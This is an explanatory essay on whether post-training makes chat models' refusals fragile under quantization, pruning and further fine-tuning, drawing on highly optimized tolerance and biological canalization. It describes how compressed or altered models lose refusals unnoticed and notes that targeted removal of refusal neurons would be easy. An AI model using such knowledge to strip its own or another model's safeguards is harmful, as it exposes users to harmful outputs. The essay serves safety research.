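# Does optimizing models toward preferred behaviour trade distributed robustness for hidden fragility?

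## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Large language models are programs that continue text. Chat assistants are language models that developers have trained further to answer questions helpfully and decline harmful requests. Suppose a developer finishes a chat assistant with three billion weights (the adjustable numbers that determine what it writes), checks that it declines the harmful requests in a standard test set, and publishes it as a file of about six gigabytes. Someone else then runs one command that rounds every weight to one of sixteen values. The new file is under two gigabytes and fits easily on a laptop, and other people start to download it.

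Usually nobody has checked whether a compressed copy of a model still declines the same requests as the original. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, describes such copies as the normal form of chat models on laptops and phones, often made by third parties. They are nearly as capable as the originals, and capability is usually all that anyone checks. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, also says that people often screen compressed copies for quality first and for safety later, if at all.

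The broader suspicion is that training toward preferred behaviour might make that behaviour depend on a few parts of the network, so that the model passes its tests but breaks under changes nobody planned for. After pretraining alone, a network may spread its abilities over many parts and so tolerate a good deal of damage. Two older theories suggest a similar pattern: highly optimized tolerance, from engineering and physics, and canalization, from biology. Researchers most often measure refusal, which is when a model declines a harmful request. Its counterpart is the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils, which many papers call the attack success rate.

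### How developers make a chat model, and how others alter it

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model receives a very large body of text and predicts each next token, a word or a piece of a word. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model. It will continue a recipe or a court judgment, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

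Post-training covers all the later training that shapes behaviour. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a fully open model, describes a typical order of supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimization, then reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good responses, and the model learns to predict those responses token by token, much as it learned to predict web pages. Preference optimization uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked, and raises the probability of the better response relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scorer grades them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scorer may be a second model trained to predict human preferences. For tasks with checkable answers, it may be a fixed rule, a variant that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes.

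These stages use far less data than pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe without the reinforcement learning, used 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 preference pairs, whereas pretraining corpora contain trillions of tokens. This difference is a reason to suspect that post-training adds only a thin layer of behaviour, but it isn't proof, because a short training run can still change many weights slightly.

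A released model's weights stay fixed while it runs, but its activations, the intermediate numbers each layer computes from a text, change with the prompt. Within a layer, attention heads move information between positions in the text, and neurons transform the information at each position. A "part" of the network can be any of these units, down to a single weight.

A perturbation is any change to a model's weights, activations or inputs. It is unanticipated if training did not prepare the model for it. Three kinds are routine once a model is public:

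- Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, for example 4 bits instead of 16. A common scheme takes the weights in groups of 64, lays sixteen evenly spaced levels across the range of each group, and moves every weight to the nearest level. If a group runs from −0.30 to 0.30, the levels lie 0.04 apart, and a weight of 0.05 becomes 0.06. The difference, here +0.01, is the rounding error.
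- Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole parts, usually to make the model smaller.
- Further fine-tuning means that a new owner continues the training on other data, say a company's customer-service transcripts, often for reasons that have nothing to do with safety.

### Different parts or spare copies

Robustness is the persistence of some trait under some perturbation, and Félix and Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolution*, insist that a biologist must name both before the word means anything. We must also name both for models, as in "refusal of plainly worded harmful requests, under 4-bit rounding", which we can test.

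The biologist Andreas Wagner (2005), in *Distributed robustness versus redundancy as causes of mutational robustness*, distinguished two reasons why an organism may survive the loss of a gene. Under redundancy, the genome contains a backup copy that does the same job. Under distributed robustness, many different parts contribute to a function, and the rest keep it going although none of them is a copy of the missing one. As an example of redundancy, Félix and Wagner describe the roundworm *C. elegans*, in which a defective cell that should form part of the egg-laying organ can be replaced by another cell of the same group. Their example of distributed robustness is a cell that has one metabolic pathway blocked but may still make the product along another pathway, which has no equivalent enzyme in common with the first.

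Yeast can lose any one of about 80% of its genes without an effect on viability or growth rate in several environments, and spare copies of genes explain only a small part of this tolerance, according to *Robustness and Specificity in Signal Transduction via Physiologic Protein Interaction Networks*. Other researchers dispute that distributed robustness matters more than spare copies, as *Mutational Robustness of Gene Regulatory Networks* notes. Under a wide enough range of chemical and environmental stresses, though, nearly every gene proved necessary for the best growth in at least one condition, so a part that looks idle in a standard test may be needed elsewhere.

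Deleting parts one at a time is also not enough. In the roundworm, losing either of two genes that restrain a signalling pathway leaves the egg-laying organ normal, but losing both produces too much of its tissue. The two genes act in different ways, so neither is a backup for the other.

In a language model, redundancy would mean something like two attention heads that compute the same warning signal. Distributed robustness would mean that refusal draws on several different cues, such as the dangerous item in a request, the stated purpose and the earlier conversation, so that the model can still refuse when one cue fails. Post-training could in principle weaken either.

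### Four claims in one

The suspicion about post-training bundles together four claims, which can be true or false separately:

1. Post-training concentrates computation, so that the preferred behaviour depends on a few parts of the network.
2. Concentration makes the model more fragile.
3. The fragility is the price of the preferred behaviour, and no training method can avoid it.
4. Ordinary tests do not show it.

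Concentrating a behaviour in a few neurons does not necessarily make it fragile. Suppose refusal needs all ten of a particular set of neurons, and pruning removes 1% of all neurons at random. All ten survive with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. A behaviour that needed every one of a thousand neurons would almost never survive, because 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.00004. But if any 900 of those thousand were enough, the behaviour would almost always survive. Targeted damage is different, because someone who knew where the ten refusal neurons were could easily remove them. Robustness therefore depends less on how many neurons are involved than on whether the remaining ones can carry out the function, and whether the damage is random or aimed at the neurons that matter.

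Fragility can also arise without concentration. If a model's choice between refusing and complying is close, a small change almost anywhere in the model may reverse that choice, however many parts contribute to it.

The boldest of the four claims is that optimizing a model toward preferred behaviour must make it more fragile. A single training method that produced the same behaviour and the same general ability without the added fragility would refute it. No number of fragile models could establish it, because a better method might still turn up. Establishing it requires an argument for why the trade must occur, and the two older theories are attractive because they offer one.

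Hidden fragility is a sensitivity to some perturbation that does not show in a model's behaviour until the perturbation occurs, so a safety test of the unperturbed original misses it by definition. When the perturbation is compression, it is an open question whether the usual checks on the compressed copy would catch the damage. *Fidelity Is Not Safety* (2026) lists those checks: perplexity (how badly the model predicts ordinary text) no more than about 1.15 times that of the original, accuracy on standard tasks, and a measure of how closely the copy's internal representations match the original's. None of these checks requires giving the copy a harmful request.

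### The missing baseline

It is hard to test whether post-training makes a model's refusals more fragile by damaging the model before and after, because a base model has no trained refusal to lose. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 harmful prompts and counted the replies that opened with a stock refusal phrase. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, refused 21% of the time and the chat version 98%. If pruning hypothetically cut these rates to 11% and 68%, the chat model would lose more percentage points (30 against 10) but a smaller share of its refusals (31% against 48%). There is no principled way to choose between these two measures of fragility.

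Some researchers were surprised that base models refuse at all. The post *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that three base models refused 48% of harmful requests on average, against 90% for their chat versions. The 48% is hard to use as a baseline because it depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. A follow-up check in the discussion below the post found that the base model Pythia-12B refused 13% of harmful requests under a bare question-and-answer template, but all of them when the prompt opened by describing a helpful and polite assistant. Many of the replies in the second case said only that the model did not understand the request or could not help. A test that counts refusal phrases cannot easily distinguish such replies from refusals on grounds of harm.

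It is also unclear whether the base and chat versions of a model refuse through the same mechanism. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) describes the mechanism in chat models as mostly new in post-training, with a weak precursor in the base model, whereas Kissane and colleagues think post-training strengthened an existing mechanism in two of their three models. The two training stages are also becoming less distinct. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) trains safety behaviour into the model during pretraining, so base models of that sort already have safety behaviour that post-training could weaken. For most other models, there is no direct measurement of whether refusal is more fragile than it was before post-training.

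### Three comparisons that remain

Researchers can still compare a base model with its post-trained version on abilities that both have. Du and colleagues used simple factual statements, such as that a city is in a certain country, and put four worked examples in each prompt so that even the base model would answer "true" or "false". They were comparing the internals of the two models, but the same prompts could be used to test robustness by perturbing both models equally and measuring which loses more accuracy. This would show whether post-training has made the network as a whole more fragile. It would reveal little about refusal, which could be fragile even if the rest of the model were robust.

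Comparing safety behaviour with general ability within one model gets closer to the practical worry. Kadadekar put 51 combinations of model and storage format through the same quality and safety tests, and flagged a copy as a hidden danger if quality stayed within two percentage points of the original while refusal fell by at least ten. This design needs no base model, but it compares points of refusal with points of quality, which are different units, and the thresholds of two and ten are a matter of judgement. It also doesn't show why refusal fell. Most models learn to refuse late in training and from relatively little data, and a harmless habit learned the same way, such as always answering in a fixed format, might break just as easily. If so, the fragility would not come from the preference for safe behaviour in particular.

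The remaining comparison is between post-training methods. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained each of three base models in three ways: plain supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning on examples that reason about safety before answering, and a form of preference optimization. They kept the training settings the same, but the data didn't match perfectly, because preference optimization needs pairs of responses and so used 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000. Experiments of this type bear most directly on the claimed trade-off. If two methods yield equal refusal but one leaves the model more fragile, the extra fragility wasn't needed to reach that level of refusal. The comparison is harder to interpret when the methods produce different amounts of refusal, as they usually do.

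### Changes of equal size

Suppose one of these experiments finds a drop in refusal after quantization. The particular pattern of rounding errors may have caused the drop, or any change to the weights of that size might have had the same effect. Distinguishing these explanations requires a matched perturbation, a control change that is as large as the real one but has a different pattern.

Kaya builds several controls. If W is a matrix of original weights and E is the rounding error, the quantized copy has weights W + E. A mirror copy, W − E, moves every weight by the same amount in the opposite direction. Other controls shuffle the errors within each group of 64 weights or replace them with random noise. Each control changes every row of the matrix by the same total amount as real rounding, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If the shuffled and random copies shift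 refusal in the same direction as real rounding, and the mirror copy doesn't reverse the shift, then any disturbance of that size tends to shift refusal in that direction. Otherwise, the pattern of the errors is responsible.

Kaya also includes an 8-bit copy of the model, which predicts ordinary text about as well as the original. Even this small change can flip individual replies between refusing and complying, so a flipped reply is not evidence of damage by itself. The relevant measure is the shift in the overall refusal rate.

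Experiments that delete parts of a network need equally careful controls. If researchers search for the hundred neurons that matter most to refusal, remove them, and find that refusal collapses, a hundred random neurons make a poor control because they weren't chosen by a search. A fairer control would be to search equally hard for the hundred neurons that matter most to some other ability, remove those, and measure how badly that ability collapses. The size of a change can also be measured in more than one way. Two changes that move the weights equally far may reduce the model's general ability by quite different amounts, so a difference in fragility that appears under one way of matching can shrink or vanish under another.

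## Systems optimized for expected hazards: highly optimized tolerance

Highly optimized tolerance, or HOT, is a theory of systems that engineers or natural selection have tuned to work well despite known hazards. The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle proposed it to explain why power grids, computer networks and living cells withstand most disturbances but sometimes collapse after a trivial one. They think the same tuning causes both the robustness and the collapses. *Highly Optimized Tolerance* illustrates this with a toy forest simple enough to show where the fragility comes from.

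### The forest model

The forest is a 32 by 32 grid of sites, each holding one tree or nothing. A single spark lands on one of the sites. If the site is empty, nothing burns. If it holds a tree, the fire spreads from tree to tree, moving up, down, left and right, and stops at empty sites. The yield is the share of all sites that still hold a tree afterwards, averaged over the places where the spark could land. Empty sites reduce the yield because they grow no timber, but a forest without them burns down completely.

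If the forester plants at random, the trees form small separate clusters while the forest is sparse, so fires stay small and each extra tree adds to the yield. At a critical density, about 59% of the sites on a large grid, the clusters join into one that spans the forest. Beyond that point, extra trees mostly add fuel, and the yield falls toward zero.

A forester who knows where sparks tend to land can do much better. Carlson and Doyle made sparks most likely in the upper left corner of the grid. The probability of a spark falls to about 40% of its peak a tenth of the way along one side, and to about 15% a tenth of the way along the other. They started with an empty grid and added trees one at a time, always at the site that gave the highest expected yield. The trees ended up in compact blocks separated by thin firebreaks of empty sites. The firebreaks are closer together where sparks are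 more common, so the blocks there are smaller. The yield exceeds 0.9, so at most 102 of the 1,024 sites are empty.

This forest has weaknesses that a random one lacks. If one firebreak site holds a tree by mistake, fire spreads through it into the surrounding blocks. In a random forest, one extra tree hardly changes the distribution of fire sizes. The planned forest also depends on sparks landing where the forester expected them. Carlson and Doyle considered a forest optimized for one bell-shaped distribution of sparks and then exposed to sparks that were equally likely everywhere. Large fires became more common than small ones, because the big blocks in the regions where few sparks had been expected now caught most of them.

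The forester calculates the yield assuming intact firebreaks and the expected sparks, so neither weakness affects it. In this sense the fragility is hidden, and a higher yield is no evidence against it.

### A fixed budget for protection

The trade-off is easier to calculate without the geometry. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, Manning, Carlson and Doyle analyse a version in which a designer divides a limited protection budget among several hazards. Hazard i strikes with probability pᵢ and receives a share rᵢ of the budget. In the simplest case the loss is lᵢ = 1/rᵢ, so doubling the protection halves the damage, just as doubling the number of firebreaks along a line of trees roughly halves the length of each segment. The designer chooses shares that add up to 1 and minimize the expected loss, the sum of pᵢ/rᵢ.

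At the best allocation, moving a little of the budget from one hazard to another cannot reduce the expected loss. Extra protection against hazard i reduces that loss at the rate pᵢ/rᵢ², so this rate must be equal for all hazards, which makes rᵢ proportional to √pᵢ. Since the shares add up to 1, rᵢ = √pᵢ / Σ√pⱼ, and the expected loss is (Σ√pⱼ)².

Take three hazards with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Their square roots are 0.949, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 1.349.

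| Hazard | Probability | Best share of budget | Loss if it strikes | Loss under equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.90 | 0.703 | 1.42 | 3 |
| Occasional | 0.09 | 0.222 | 4.50 | 3 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 0.074 | 13.49 | 3 |

The expected loss is 1.349², or about 1.82, against 3 for a designer who protects equally against everything. Now suppose the probabilities reverse, so that the rare hazard becomes the common one. Equal shares still give an expected loss of 3. The tuned design gives 0.01 × 1.42 + 0.09 × 4.50 + 0.90 × 13.49, or about 12.6. Tuning cut the loss by 39% while the forecast was right and more than quadrupled it when the forecast was wrong. (Manning and colleagues subtract 1 from every loss so that full protection brings the loss to zero. This lowers all the figures by 1 and leaves the best shares unchanged.)

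In this model the trade is unavoidable only because the budget is fixed. Since the shares add up to 1, the reciprocals of the losses do too, so any design that brings one of the three losses below 3 must push another above 3. With a budget 4.5 times as large, divided in the same proportions, even the rare hazard would cause a loss slightly below 3, and the tuned design would beat the old equal-shares design on every hazard. Equal shares of the larger budget would protect even better against the rare hazard, so specialization would still sacrifice some protection.

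### Giving up a little average yield

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, objected to the forester's goal of maximizing average yield because it allows occasional ruinous fires even if every firebreak is intact and the sparks fall as expected. They replaced average yield with a measure that gives extra weight to large losses, as economists do for a risk-averse investor. On a grid of 128 by 128 sites, the mean yield fell from 0.904 to 0.900 under fairly strong risk aversion and to 0.888 under stronger aversion, but the largest fires became much rarer and fires that burn the whole forest disappeared. They called the result COLD, for "constrained optimization with limited deviations".

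Newman and colleagues conjectured that the same design would also be more robust to faulty firebreaks and unexpected sparks. Its largest blocks are smaller, so less burns when two of them merge or when sparks land in a neglected region. Carlson and Doyle had similarly suggested that engineers can accept less than the peak yield to gain some margin. But Newman and colleagues warned that risk aversion could reduce performance more in other models, including the resource version.

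The three-hazard example supports the conjecture. If a designer minimizes the expected square of the loss, which gives large losses more weight, the shares become proportional to the cube roots of the probabilities. The expected loss rises from 1.82 to 1.92, about 6%. The worst loss falls from 13.5 to 7.6, and the expected loss under reversed probabilities falls from 12.6 to 7.1. This trade-off is normal near a smooth optimum, where a small step away barely raises the expected loss but immediately reduces the worst loss. So even where better performance requires some fragility, most of that fragility may come from the last few percent of performance.

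HOT also predicts that the sizes of losses follow a power law. In a forest, the share of fires larger than a given size falls as a fixed power of that size. The fit with data depends on the version of the model. The resource version gives an exponent of −0.5, which is close to the figure for real forest fires, but Newman and colleagues derived −1.5 for a two-dimensional forest. Other mechanisms also produce power laws, and Carlson and Doyle themselves consider power laws the least important feature of a HOT system. A good match with wildfires is therefore little reason to expect hidden fragility in a neural network.

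### Where the trade is a theorem

In *Complexity and robustness* (2002), Carlson and Doyle described intricate structure and robust-yet-fragile behaviour as "inevitably intertwined". Their models illustrate this claim but don't prove it for systems in general. Control theory, Doyle's field, has a proven trade-off of this kind.

Consider an autopilot that holds an aircraft level in gusty air. Slow gusts and fast gusts are disturbances of different frequencies. At each frequency ω, the sensitivity |S(ω)| is the factor by which the feedback shrinks or magnifies a disturbance, so 0.5 means that the autopilot halves its effect and 2 means that it doubles it. Bode's sensitivity integral, which bears the name of the engineer Hendrik Bode, adds up the logarithm of this factor over all frequencies from zero to infinity. For a stable aircraft the total is exactly zero:

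∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0

The logarithm is negative at frequencies where the autopilot shrinks disturbances, so the autopilot must magnify them at other frequencies. Halving the effect of gusts across one band of frequencies would require, for instance, doubling it across another band of the same width. The engineer could instead accept a magnification of about 7% across a band ten times as wide. The theorem fixes the total but not the height of the peak, although real hardware cannot respond at unlimited frequencies, which limits how thinly the magnification can be spread.

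The result holds for linear systems whose properties don't change over time, and Schuster (2025), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, gives the remaining conditions. The open-loop transfer function, which describes how the autopilot and aircraft together respond at each frequency, must be a ratio of two polynomials. The denominator's degree must be at least two higher than the numerator's, so that the response falls at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies. The complete system with feedback must also be stable. If the aircraft on its own would drift away from level flight exponentially, the integral equals π times the sum of its unstable growth rates instead of zero, and the magnification must outweigh the reduction. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) quotes the control engineer Gunter Stein, who called this constraint "conservation of sensitivity dirt".

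An engineer who has checked these conditions knows that a weak frequency exists without having to find it. HOT gives no such certainty about a real system until someone shows that the system's protection draws on a fixed amount of resources. To establish the claim about post-training as firmly as Bode's integral, someone would have to identify a quantity and prove that training can only shift it from one kind of perturbation to another.

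### An immune system that learns from past infections

The forester knows the distribution of sparks in advance. A system that adapts to the hazards it has already met is more like a model that learns from examples. Stromberg and Carlson (2006) simulated an ageing immune system of this kind in *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence*.

Naive immune cells, which have not yet met an infection, carry random receptors, so together they offer some protection against almost any pathogen. After an infection, some descendants of the cells that recognized it remain as memory cells and speed up the next response. In one simulated case, the loss, measured as the total amount of the pathogen over the course of the illness, was 8,860 for a first infection and 1,525 for a second with the same pathogen. But the body keeps the combined number of naive and memory cells roughly constant (33,000 in the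 main simulation), so each added memory cell leaves room for one fewer naive cell.

Stromberg and Carlson exposed this system to 400 infections of 36 possible kinds, a few of them very common and many rare. The expected loss fell until roughly the 250th infection, then rose because few naive cells remained to deal with anything new. The spread between small and large losses widened throughout the run. Someone who tracked only the average would have seen improvement for roughly 250 infections while the danger from rare infections was already growing.

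No cell in the simulation wears out, so the decline comes from specialization alone. Stromberg and Carlson acknowledge that real immune systems may also deteriorate in other ways, and their results come from a simulation without patient data. The limit on cell numbers forces a tradeoff, as the fixed budget does in the resource version. If the body could add memory cells without giving up naive ones, remembering old infections would not make new ones more dangerous.

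### Sparks and firebreaks in a language model

In a chat model, harmful requests correspond to sparks and harmful answers to fires. The expected hazards are defined by the examples of harmful requests that developers collect for post-training. The firebreaks are whatever computations turn a harmful request into a refusal. Firebreaks reduce the yield because no tree grows on them, and refusals similarly make a model less useful when it declines harmless requests that merely look dangerous.

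An unfamiliar type of harmful request then corresponds to a change in where sparks land. Quantization, pruning and further fine-tuning are more like trees growing in a firebreak, because they alter the protection itself. HOT gives reason to worry about both kinds of change. Training aimed at common harmful requests may leave little protection against rare ones, and an efficient design has no second firebreak behind the first, since the extra empty sites would reduce the yield.

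The scarce resource is harder to identify. It could be training data, since a developer who has room for 20,000 safety prompts and adds more about weapons must drop some about fraud. That limit is real, but spending more money can raise it. Developers also often limit how far preference optimization and reinforcement learning may move a model from its starting point, so the allowed change is a limited resource too. The trade-off would be strictest if the model's weights were scarce, so that protecting one behaviour took capacity away from another.

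Language models may have spare capacity. *Fault Tolerance in Distributed Neural Computing* (2015), which concerns much older and smaller networks, describes neural networks as having more units than their tasks need. It also reports a dissenting view, from von Seelen and Mallot, that a network uses all its resources to balance accuracy against computing time. If language models do have spare capacity, post-training could add protection for refusal without taking it from anything else.

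Spare units don't automatically protect a behaviour, though. The same work summarizes experiments by Carter and Segee in which pruning did not significantly reduce the fault tolerance of multilayer networks, so the pruned units had evidently contributed little to it. Training would have to make spare units protective, and ordinary post-training doesn't reward this because it never scores a damaged copy of the model.

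Fragile refusals could thus result from neglect, without any trade-off. If so, including rounding errors in training could make refusals robust to them with little loss elsewhere. But if the model's capacity is scarce, the same repair would reduce general ability or weaken some other protection. A fragile model looks the same in both cases, so developers could tell them apart only by attempting the repair.

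### Local search is enough

Another objection is that post-training may not optimize well enough for HOT to apply. Gradient descent, the standard algorithm for adjusting a model's weights, improves them in small steps and does not search all possible networks for the best one.

Carlson and Doyle's forester didn't search every possible forest either. With 90% of the sites planted, their procedure considers about a hundred places for the next tree, whereas more than 10¹⁴⁰ forests of that density are possible. Even blind variation with selection can produce firebreaks. In *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002) let a population of 1,000 small forests evolve. Each forest left two offspring per generation, a mutation occasionally added or removed a tree, and the forests with the lowest yields died out. Firebreaks appeared in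 the regions with frequent sparks.

Zhou and colleagues scored one type of forest, the "tortoises", on its average yield over all possible sparks, and another, the "hares", on its yield after a single random spark. The hares lost their firebreaks in low-risk regions, grew denser and crowded out most of the tortoises. Eventually a spark landed in the far corner and killed nearly all the hares, and the tortoises took over the space until the hares outcompeted them again. Both types evolved through the same mutations in the same environment, so the difference in fragility came from the scoring.

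Each step of post-training likewise uses a small batch of examples, but the effects of many batches accumulate. When hazards occur regularly in the training data, the process therefore resembles the tortoises' scoring. If a hazard never occurs there, as with 4-bit rounding, even a very long run protects against it only by accident.

The analogy is also weaker on how damage spreads. A gap in a firebreak matters because fire spreads through every connected tree. In a language model, a rounding error in one layer may grow or shrink as it passes to the next. We can't tell from the forest model which will happen, so only measurements on actual networks can show how far the damage spreads.

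### How to recognize a HOT system

Carlson and Doyle propose testing whether a system is HOT by rearranging its small details, varying the conditions at its boundaries, or replacing its most specialized elements with more random versions. If its behaviour changes radically, the system is probably HOT. In their example, the flow of water in a straight, smooth pipe can stay orderly up to a Reynolds number (a measure of how strongly the flow tends toward turbulence) of 100,000, but in rough and twisting pipes it becomes turbulent below 1,000. The smooth pipe carries far more water under the same pressure, but slight roughness or vibration can disrupt its flow.

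Nayak, Salim and colleagues (2008), in *A Test of Highly Optimized Tolerance Reveals Fragile Cell-Cycle Mechanisms*, varied the reaction rates in three mathematical models of cell division. In a model of the checkpoint that responds to DNA damage, 13 of 40 reaction steps accounted for 95% of the sensitivity, compared with 29 of 44 in a model of an earlier checkpoint. The researchers counted the uneven sensitivity, and the overlap between fragile steps and the targets of cancer drugs, as support for HOT. But a network that nothing has optimized might also have a few sensitive steps. Optimization can explain the sensitivity only if it is greater than in a less optimized version of the same system.

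The two examples also differ in how badly an optimized system fails. A smooth pipe that is roughened loses its advantage and becomes something like an ordinary pipe. In the three-hazard example, the tuned design did four times worse than the untuned one when the forecast was wrong. Damage to a chat model could likewise return refusal to the base model's level or, more seriously, push it below that level. Base models give no reliable baseline for refusal, so comparing stages of post-training is more practical.

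Researchers could take copies of a model from several points in post-training, choose those that refuse at nearly the same rate, and perturb them equally. A small rearrangement could be a shuffled set of rounding errors, like those in Kaya's controls. A change at the boundary could be a different chat template, the fixed text that marks where each message begins and ends. Researchers could replace specialized elements with random ones by swapping part of post-training's weight change for a random change of the same size. If post-training makes refusal HOT, the later copies should handle the kinds of request that training covered better than the earlier copies do, but lose more of their refusals under these other changes, and this gap should widen with more post-training. If early and late copies lose refusals at the same rate, optimization is not what makes them fragile.

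## Canalization: how development hides variation

HOT explains why a well-tuned system can break under a small change that nobody planned for. Biological development, by contrast, often withstands small changes. Wild fruit flies differ in many of their genes and grow up in different conditions, yet almost all have the same number of bristles on certain parts of the body. In 1942 the biologist Conrad Waddington proposed that natural selection adjusts development so that it reaches the same outcome despite small differences in genes or surroundings, which he called canalization.

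A canalized trait varies little even when the genes behind it vary, because development buffers the trait against genetic differences. These differences remain in the population as hidden, or "cryptic", variation, and their effects appear when the buffering fails.

### Valleys and ridges

Waddington pictured development as a marble rolling down a hillside of branching valleys, each leading to a different outcome, such as a type of cell. If something pushes the marble up the side of its valley, it rolls back down. *Canalization and Control in Automata Networks* explains that a disturbance has a lasting effect only if it pushes the marble over a ridge into another valley.

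Mitteroecker and Stansfield (2021), in *A model of developmental canalization, applied to human cranial form*, put the rolling back into a formula. If xₜ is the size of a trait at age t and μ is the size toward which it is growing, then

xₜ₊₁ − xₜ = −θ(xₜ − μ) + εₜ

where εₜ is a new random disturbance and θ is the strength of canalization. If θ is 0.5 and nothing else disturbs growth, a deviation of 8 millimetres shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. If θ is 0, the disturbances simply accumulate. When they applied a fuller version to measurements of growing children, they found strong canalization of skull size during the first five years, which halved its variance. The frontal sinuses showed none. Canalization therefore belongs to particular traits and not to an organism as a whole, just as a chat model might refuse robustly but do arithmetic fragilely, or the reverse.

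This formula describes the valley but not the ridge. The pull back toward μ grows with the deviation, so x always returns. Sudden switches from one outcome to another require a threshold, and thresholds are central to the experiments on flies.

### A defect that outlived its cause

In *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, Waddington (1953) heated pupae from a wild Edinburgh strain of fruit flies to 40 °C for four hours. Of the 2,213 flies that emerged, 747 (34%) had a gap in a small wing vein or lacked the vein entirely. Unheated flies of the same strain never had this defect. He then bred two lines, one only from flies that had developed the defect after heating and the other only from flies that had not, and heated the pupae in every generation.

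By generation 20, about 97% of the heated flies in the first line had the defect. In the second line, the share fell to 7% by generation 16, then rose above 20% again for reasons Waddington could not explain. He also left some of the first line's pupae unheated in each generation. The flies from these pupae were all normal until generation 14, when a few had the defect. He bred from such flies and obtained four lines in which 67% to 95% of the flies had the defect at an ordinary 25 °C.

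Waddington's explanation was that selection had dug a new valley, so that development now led to the defect even without heat. *Evolution of genetic assimilation* gives a simpler account, which needs a threshold but no new valley. Suppose a fly develops the defect when its level of some internal factor exceeds 100, that heating lowers this threshold to 60, and that levels in the wild strain average 50 and never reach 100. Heating then reveals which flies have the highest levels. If the experimenter breeds from those flies for long enough, the average rises until many of their descendants exceed 100 and develop the defect without heating.

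Both accounts assume that the flies already differed genetically in ways that did not show. *Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics* recounts that Waddington tested this by starting from inbred flies, which are genetically almost alike, and could not produce the effect. But according to the genetics blog Genes to Genomes, Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues later repeated the original experiment with DNA sequencing and found that new mutations can also drive the effect.

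### Removing a buffer

Suzannah Rutherford and Susan Lindquist (1998) found that impairing the protein Hsp90 exposes hidden variation. Hsp90 keeps many of a cell's signalling proteins folded and ready for use. Under stress, cells divert it to repairing damaged proteins, so less remains for the signalling proteins. When they reduced its function with mutations or drugs, flies developed abnormalities in nearly every part of the body. Which abnormalities appeared depended on the strain, so impaired Hsp90 alone did not cause any particular one.

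*The Hsp90 Capacitor, Developmental Remodeling, and Evolution* (Rutherford, Hirate and Swalla, 2007) follows one of them, a deformed eye. Researchers crossed a single affected male with normal females and bred from the affected offspring. In the fourth generation they split the flies into six lines, selecting for the deformity in three and against it in the other three. By generation 15 the deformity appeared in 80% to 90% of flies in the first three lines and in almost none in the others. Yet the Hsp90 mutation had quickly disappeared from all six lines, because flies that carried it reproduced less well. The deformity now depended on other genes, whose effects Hsp90 had masked. *Modularity and Intrinsic Evolvability of Hsp90-Buffered Change* reports that even more flies had deformed eyes when researchers crossed the mutation back into the lines, so Hsp90 had still been masking part of the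 variation.

In *Control of Canalization and Evolvability by Hsp90*, impairing the protein exposed hidden variation selectively, in the traits that had looked the most stable. The number of flies with an abnormal count of one type of bristle rose from 8 to 35, while bristle and wing traits that normally vary from fly to fly did not become more variable.

Critics proposed that low Hsp90 instead creates new mutations by letting mobile pieces of DNA move around the genome. A 2012 commentary, *Hsp90 depletion goes wild*, argues in response that this movement seems to require a much larger loss of Hsp90 than the halving that exposes hidden variation.

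Rutherford and colleagues explain the selectivity with thresholds. If a trait changes only when a signal drops below some level, individuals far above that level can lose a lot of signal without changing, while those just above it change after a small loss. Both look normal beforehand. If refusal works this way, two chat models that refuse equally often could differ greatly in how close they are to the point where they stop refusing.

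### Networks that only had to settle

Waddington thought that canalization evolves because selection favours a particular outcome and so favours anything that protects it. In *Waddington's canalization revisited*, Siegal and Bergman (2002) tested whether canalization can evolve without such selection, using simulated networks of ten genes that switch one another on and off.

An individual's genes are a table of numbers wᵢⱼ, each giving the effect of gene j on gene i. A positive number activates, a negative one represses, and zero means no connection. Development starts from a fixed pattern of gene activity and repeats one step:

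sᵢ(t+1) = f(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ(t))

Here sᵢ is the activity of gene i, between −1 (off) and +1 (on), and f is a steep S-shaped curve that maps nearly every total input to a value close to −1 or +1. If the pattern of gene activity stops changing within 100 steps, the final pattern is the individual's phenotype, or observable form. Otherwise, the individual dies.

The population starts as 500 copies of one founder whose development settles into a stable pattern. Parents pair at random, and a child takes each row of its table from one parent or the other. About one child in ten also receives a mutation, which replaces the strength of one connection with a random number. A child is less likely to survive the more its phenotype differs from the founder's, and the researchers can set how steeply its chance of survival falls. After 400 generations, they measured canalization by changing one connection at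 a time, 5,000 times in all, and recording how much the phenotype changed.

Under strong selection for the founder's pattern, the networks quickly became less sensitive to mutation. They did so about as fast when Siegal and Bergman weakened that selection, and still did when they removed it and let the patterns drift. Pairs whose children's development often failed to settle still left fewer descendants, so Siegal and Bergman removed that selection too by letting each pair try again until one child settled. Canalization still evolved, which showed that requiring development to settle was enough to produce it.

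More densely connected networks gained the most. With three quarters of the possible connections present, the share of mutations after which development still settled rose from 73% to 95%. A gene's total input gives some intuition for this. A gene with an input of +4 stays on after losing a connection that contributes +2, while a gene with an input of +0.5 turns off. Networks whose genes have inputs far from the switching point would plausibly both settle more reliably and tolerate more mutations.

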